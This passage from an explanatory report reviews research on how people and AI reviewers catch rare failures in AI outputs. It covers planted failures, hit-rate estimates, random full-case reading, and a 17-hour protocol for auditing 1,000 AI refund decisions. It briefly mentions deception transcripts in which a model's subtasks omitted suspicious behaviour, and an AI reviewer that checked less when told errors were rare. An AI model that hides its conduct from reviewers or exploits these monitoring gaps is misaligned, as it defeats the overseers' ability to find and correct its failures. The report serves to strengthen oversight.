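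Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions works best. However, when they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the order of the four groups for accuracy reversed. Looking for assumptions now made an accurate answer significantly less likely than having no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). The adjusted analysis also showed people doing better on the drafts with errors, while the unadjusted figures showed them doing worse. Both reversals may have occurred because the analysis counted inaccurate answers as accurate. If it did, the adjusted results support looking for assumptions; otherwise, they are evidence against it.

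Writing out the assumptions for reviewers may not help much either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

The most direct test of a counterexample instruction would be to ask reviewers to look for a case that a model's rationale gets wrong, but no published experiment appears to have done this. In the studies of fact-checking and exam questions, some participants read AI-written arguments against an answer, with small or unclear effects. Giving reviewers a general warning takes even less effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the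 others, though reporting that there were errors is easier than catching a particular one.

Reviewers may need a more specific instruction. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents who ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. These overseers were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others. For refunds, telling reviewers to "write down the purchase date from the receipt" would produce the necessary evidence, while telling them to "check the decision carefully" might not.

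### Why searchers miss rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The fourfold rise in simulated baggage screening was from a miss rate of 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Searchers also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes.

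Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people needed much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. People's sensitivity did not reliably change. The imaginary sparing and ready reviewers also differ in how much evidence they need. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. In most of the studies, the rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images, and few studies went below 1%.

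The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get such feedback, so the effect might be weaker for them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even start counting more borderline cases as targets when targets become rare.

Expectations can affect a reviewer even without feedback. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that checked financial drafts by looking up figures one at a time. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts had errors, although 30% did, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. With a single lookup, it caught only a third of the errors.

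The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher, and only one increased the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy added short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Since slower responses did not increase detection, there is reason to doubt that a 30-second wait would help reviewers with rare failures as much as it helped people choosing ingredients.

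Another approach replaces the yes-or-no question with a comparison. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that Taylor and colleagues removed the effect by asking people which item in an image looked most like the target. In a later study, the effect returned when people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. A refund reviewer could pick the most doubtful decision in each batch of 20, which would leave 50 of 1,000 for a closer look. The reviewer might still dismiss real failures during that closer look, and nobody appears to have tested this approach with AI outputs.

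### Planting known failures

Airports have long used software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Security officers who spot one learn at once that it was a test. These tests make threats seem more common and show how many planted threats each officer catches.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested whether such planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls. Each block had 250 ordinary images, a tenth of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that each contained a T and showed students where the T had been. In that version, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images without raising more false alarms.

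The planted targets had to match the real ones. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and each appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. When all the planted targets were one letter, people got no better at finding the other. When 80% were one letter and 20% were the other, overall detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in an experiment that tracked eye movements. People looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequently planted letter. Similarly, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how planting a water bottle in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

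That paper's own experiments were less encouraging. They compared planting with double reading, in which two people check every image and a third settles disagreements. The planting procedure used one reader per image and used the time saved to show planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With simulated tumours, readers found more of the real targets but also gave more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same. The two papers tested different comparisons. Planted targets can help a person who would otherwise search alone, but they may be no better than a second reader.

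Planting enough failures to change what reviewers expect would also take a lot of work. In the experiments with two letters, planting doubled the share of images with a target from 20% to 40%. If 1,000 refund decisions included 10 failures, the shop would have to plant about 650 more to raise the share of failures to 40%. If the shop planted only misread dates, the reviewer might get no better at noticing when the model applied the wrong policy.

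### Estimating how many failures a reviewer catches

A much smaller number of planted failures is enough for a rough estimate of the hit rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50. The hit rate is 60%, and a standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.6, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 46% to 72%.

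If the same reviewer flags six real failures, a hit rate of 60% suggests that there were about 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 in total, so the reviewer missed about four. The interval gives a range of 8 to 13 for the total. But if the reviewer catches real failures only half as often as planted ones, the estimate should be 20.

Planted failures can be easier to catch than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 security officers rate 600 images with planted threats from their own airport. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers estimated from the ratings that 34% of the airport's planted images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers at that airport caught 88% of planted threats, and some of those catches may have depended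 on the flaws.

The hit rate also depends on the size of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. They didn't always act on the errors they caught, and they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a wrong AI rating, compared with 17% after seeing a right one. Organizations that plant errors should therefore count how many wrong decisions reviewers overturn, as well as how many they doubt.

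Professionals can miss most planted errors in realistic work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, unlike the people who read chains of thought about moral judgements.

AI reviewers seem to have trouble with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Using several systems therefore helped a lot, though Litvak did not measure false alarms. We also don't know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

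### Reading whole cases at random

Planted failures can test only for problems that somebody has thought of. Reading randomly chosen cases in full can reveal others, because every case is equally likely to be chosen. For a refund, a full case means the request, the receipt, the policy, the model's decision and anything it did along the way.

The full record often contains the evidence a reviewer needs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI system to read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The mistake typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, so someone who read only the end could easily miss its origin. However, the AI system knew that every run had failed, while a reviewer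 with 10 failures in 1,000 cases would not know which cases had failed.

Finding rare failures by reading random cases takes a long time. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer needs about 2,995 random cases for a 95% chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.95. At three minutes a case, that is about 150 hours of reading, and the reviewer may still miss the failure. A reviewer who notices 60% of such failures would need nearly 5,000 cases for a 95% chance of catching one.

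When a fixed batch contains more failures, reviewers can check fewer cases and still be likely to include one. If 10 of the shop's 1,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 258 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 100 would include one on average, but it has a 35% chance of including none.

Selecting unusual cases can catch many more failures than random selection if the failures are among them. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 100 full cases and uses a computer to pick the strangest 100. If these include five of the ten failures, the reviewer sees five times as many as with random selection. If the failures look ordinary, as the kettle did, the reviewer may see fewer than with random selection.

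Combining AI flagging with ordinary review of unflagged cases gives some protection, because ordinary review can find errors the AI missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a review of payments in SNAP, the main food-assistance programme in the United States. When the simulated AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 met it if staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged all the detectable errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review could not help when staff failed to correct a flagged error, because flagged cases did not get a second review. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and no real reviewers took part.

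### A protocol for 1,000 refund decisions

The refund shop could combine these procedures in the following protocol, which checks a batch after the model has made its decisions. The shop would therefore correct wrong refusals instead of preventing them. The times assume that a full case takes three minutes.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge raw cases | Reads 100 random requests, with receipts and the policy, and decides each one without seeing the model's decision | 5 hours | Tested, on common errors only |
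| Read the explanation | Sees the model's decisions and reasons, and passes every disagreement to a colleague | 1 hour 40 minutes | Order tested on common errors; passing on disagreements inferred |
| List what it fails to cover | Writes down the kinds of case that the explanation leaves open | 30 minutes | Untested |
| Check planted failures | Reads 50 planted failures, mixed in with the atypical cases | 2 hours 30 minutes | Tested in image searches, but not with AI explanations |
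| Check atypical cases | Reads 150 unusual cases, chosen partly from the list | 7 hours 30 minutes | Inferred |

None of these steps has direct evidence from reviewers looking for failures that occur in 1% of AI outputs. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks, so even the tested steps may work differently in a real shop.

When judging the raw cases, the reviewer records the purchase date and a decision. The reviewer sees the receipt and policy without the model's decision, much as people in the fact-checking study saw quotations without a verdict. That format helped them until they had more practice. The reviewer's first judgement stays on record when they read the explanation. If the kettle is among these 100 cases, the reviewer will have written "3 November, approve", and the disagreement with the model goes to a colleague.

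The kettle will probably not be among them, so the reviewer has to find it by using the list. For each fact that the thirty-day rule depends on, the reviewer asks how the model could have got it wrong. A date might be ambiguous, a receipt might be missing, or the goods might be faulty and so have a longer limit. The reviewer should write this list without the model's help, because the model's own subtasks left out the suspicious behaviour in the deception transcripts.

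Some items on the list will match too many cases. For instance, swapping the day and month turns about 36% of the dates in a year into a different valid date. A computer can narrow these cases down to refusals that would become approvals if the date were read the other way, including the kettle. It can fill the remaining places with other unusual cases, such as very large refunds.

The planted failures should look like ordinary requests and cover several items on the list. The share of them that the reviewer catches applies only to this pile, where at least a quarter of the cases are failures, and is probably higher than it would be in routine review. If the reviewer finds several real failures, explaining them together may help, since explaining helped people find a better rule when most of the rankings they saw contradicted their first idea.

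The protocol takes about 17 hours, compared with 50 for reading all 1,000 cases. The random cases would contain one of the ten failures on average. If the atypical cases contain five more and the reviewer catches 60% of the failures in both groups, the shop finds three or four. If the atypical cases contain no more failures than a random selection would, it finds one or two. A reviewer who read everything at the same hit rate would find six, but the low-prevalence effect might well reduce that number.
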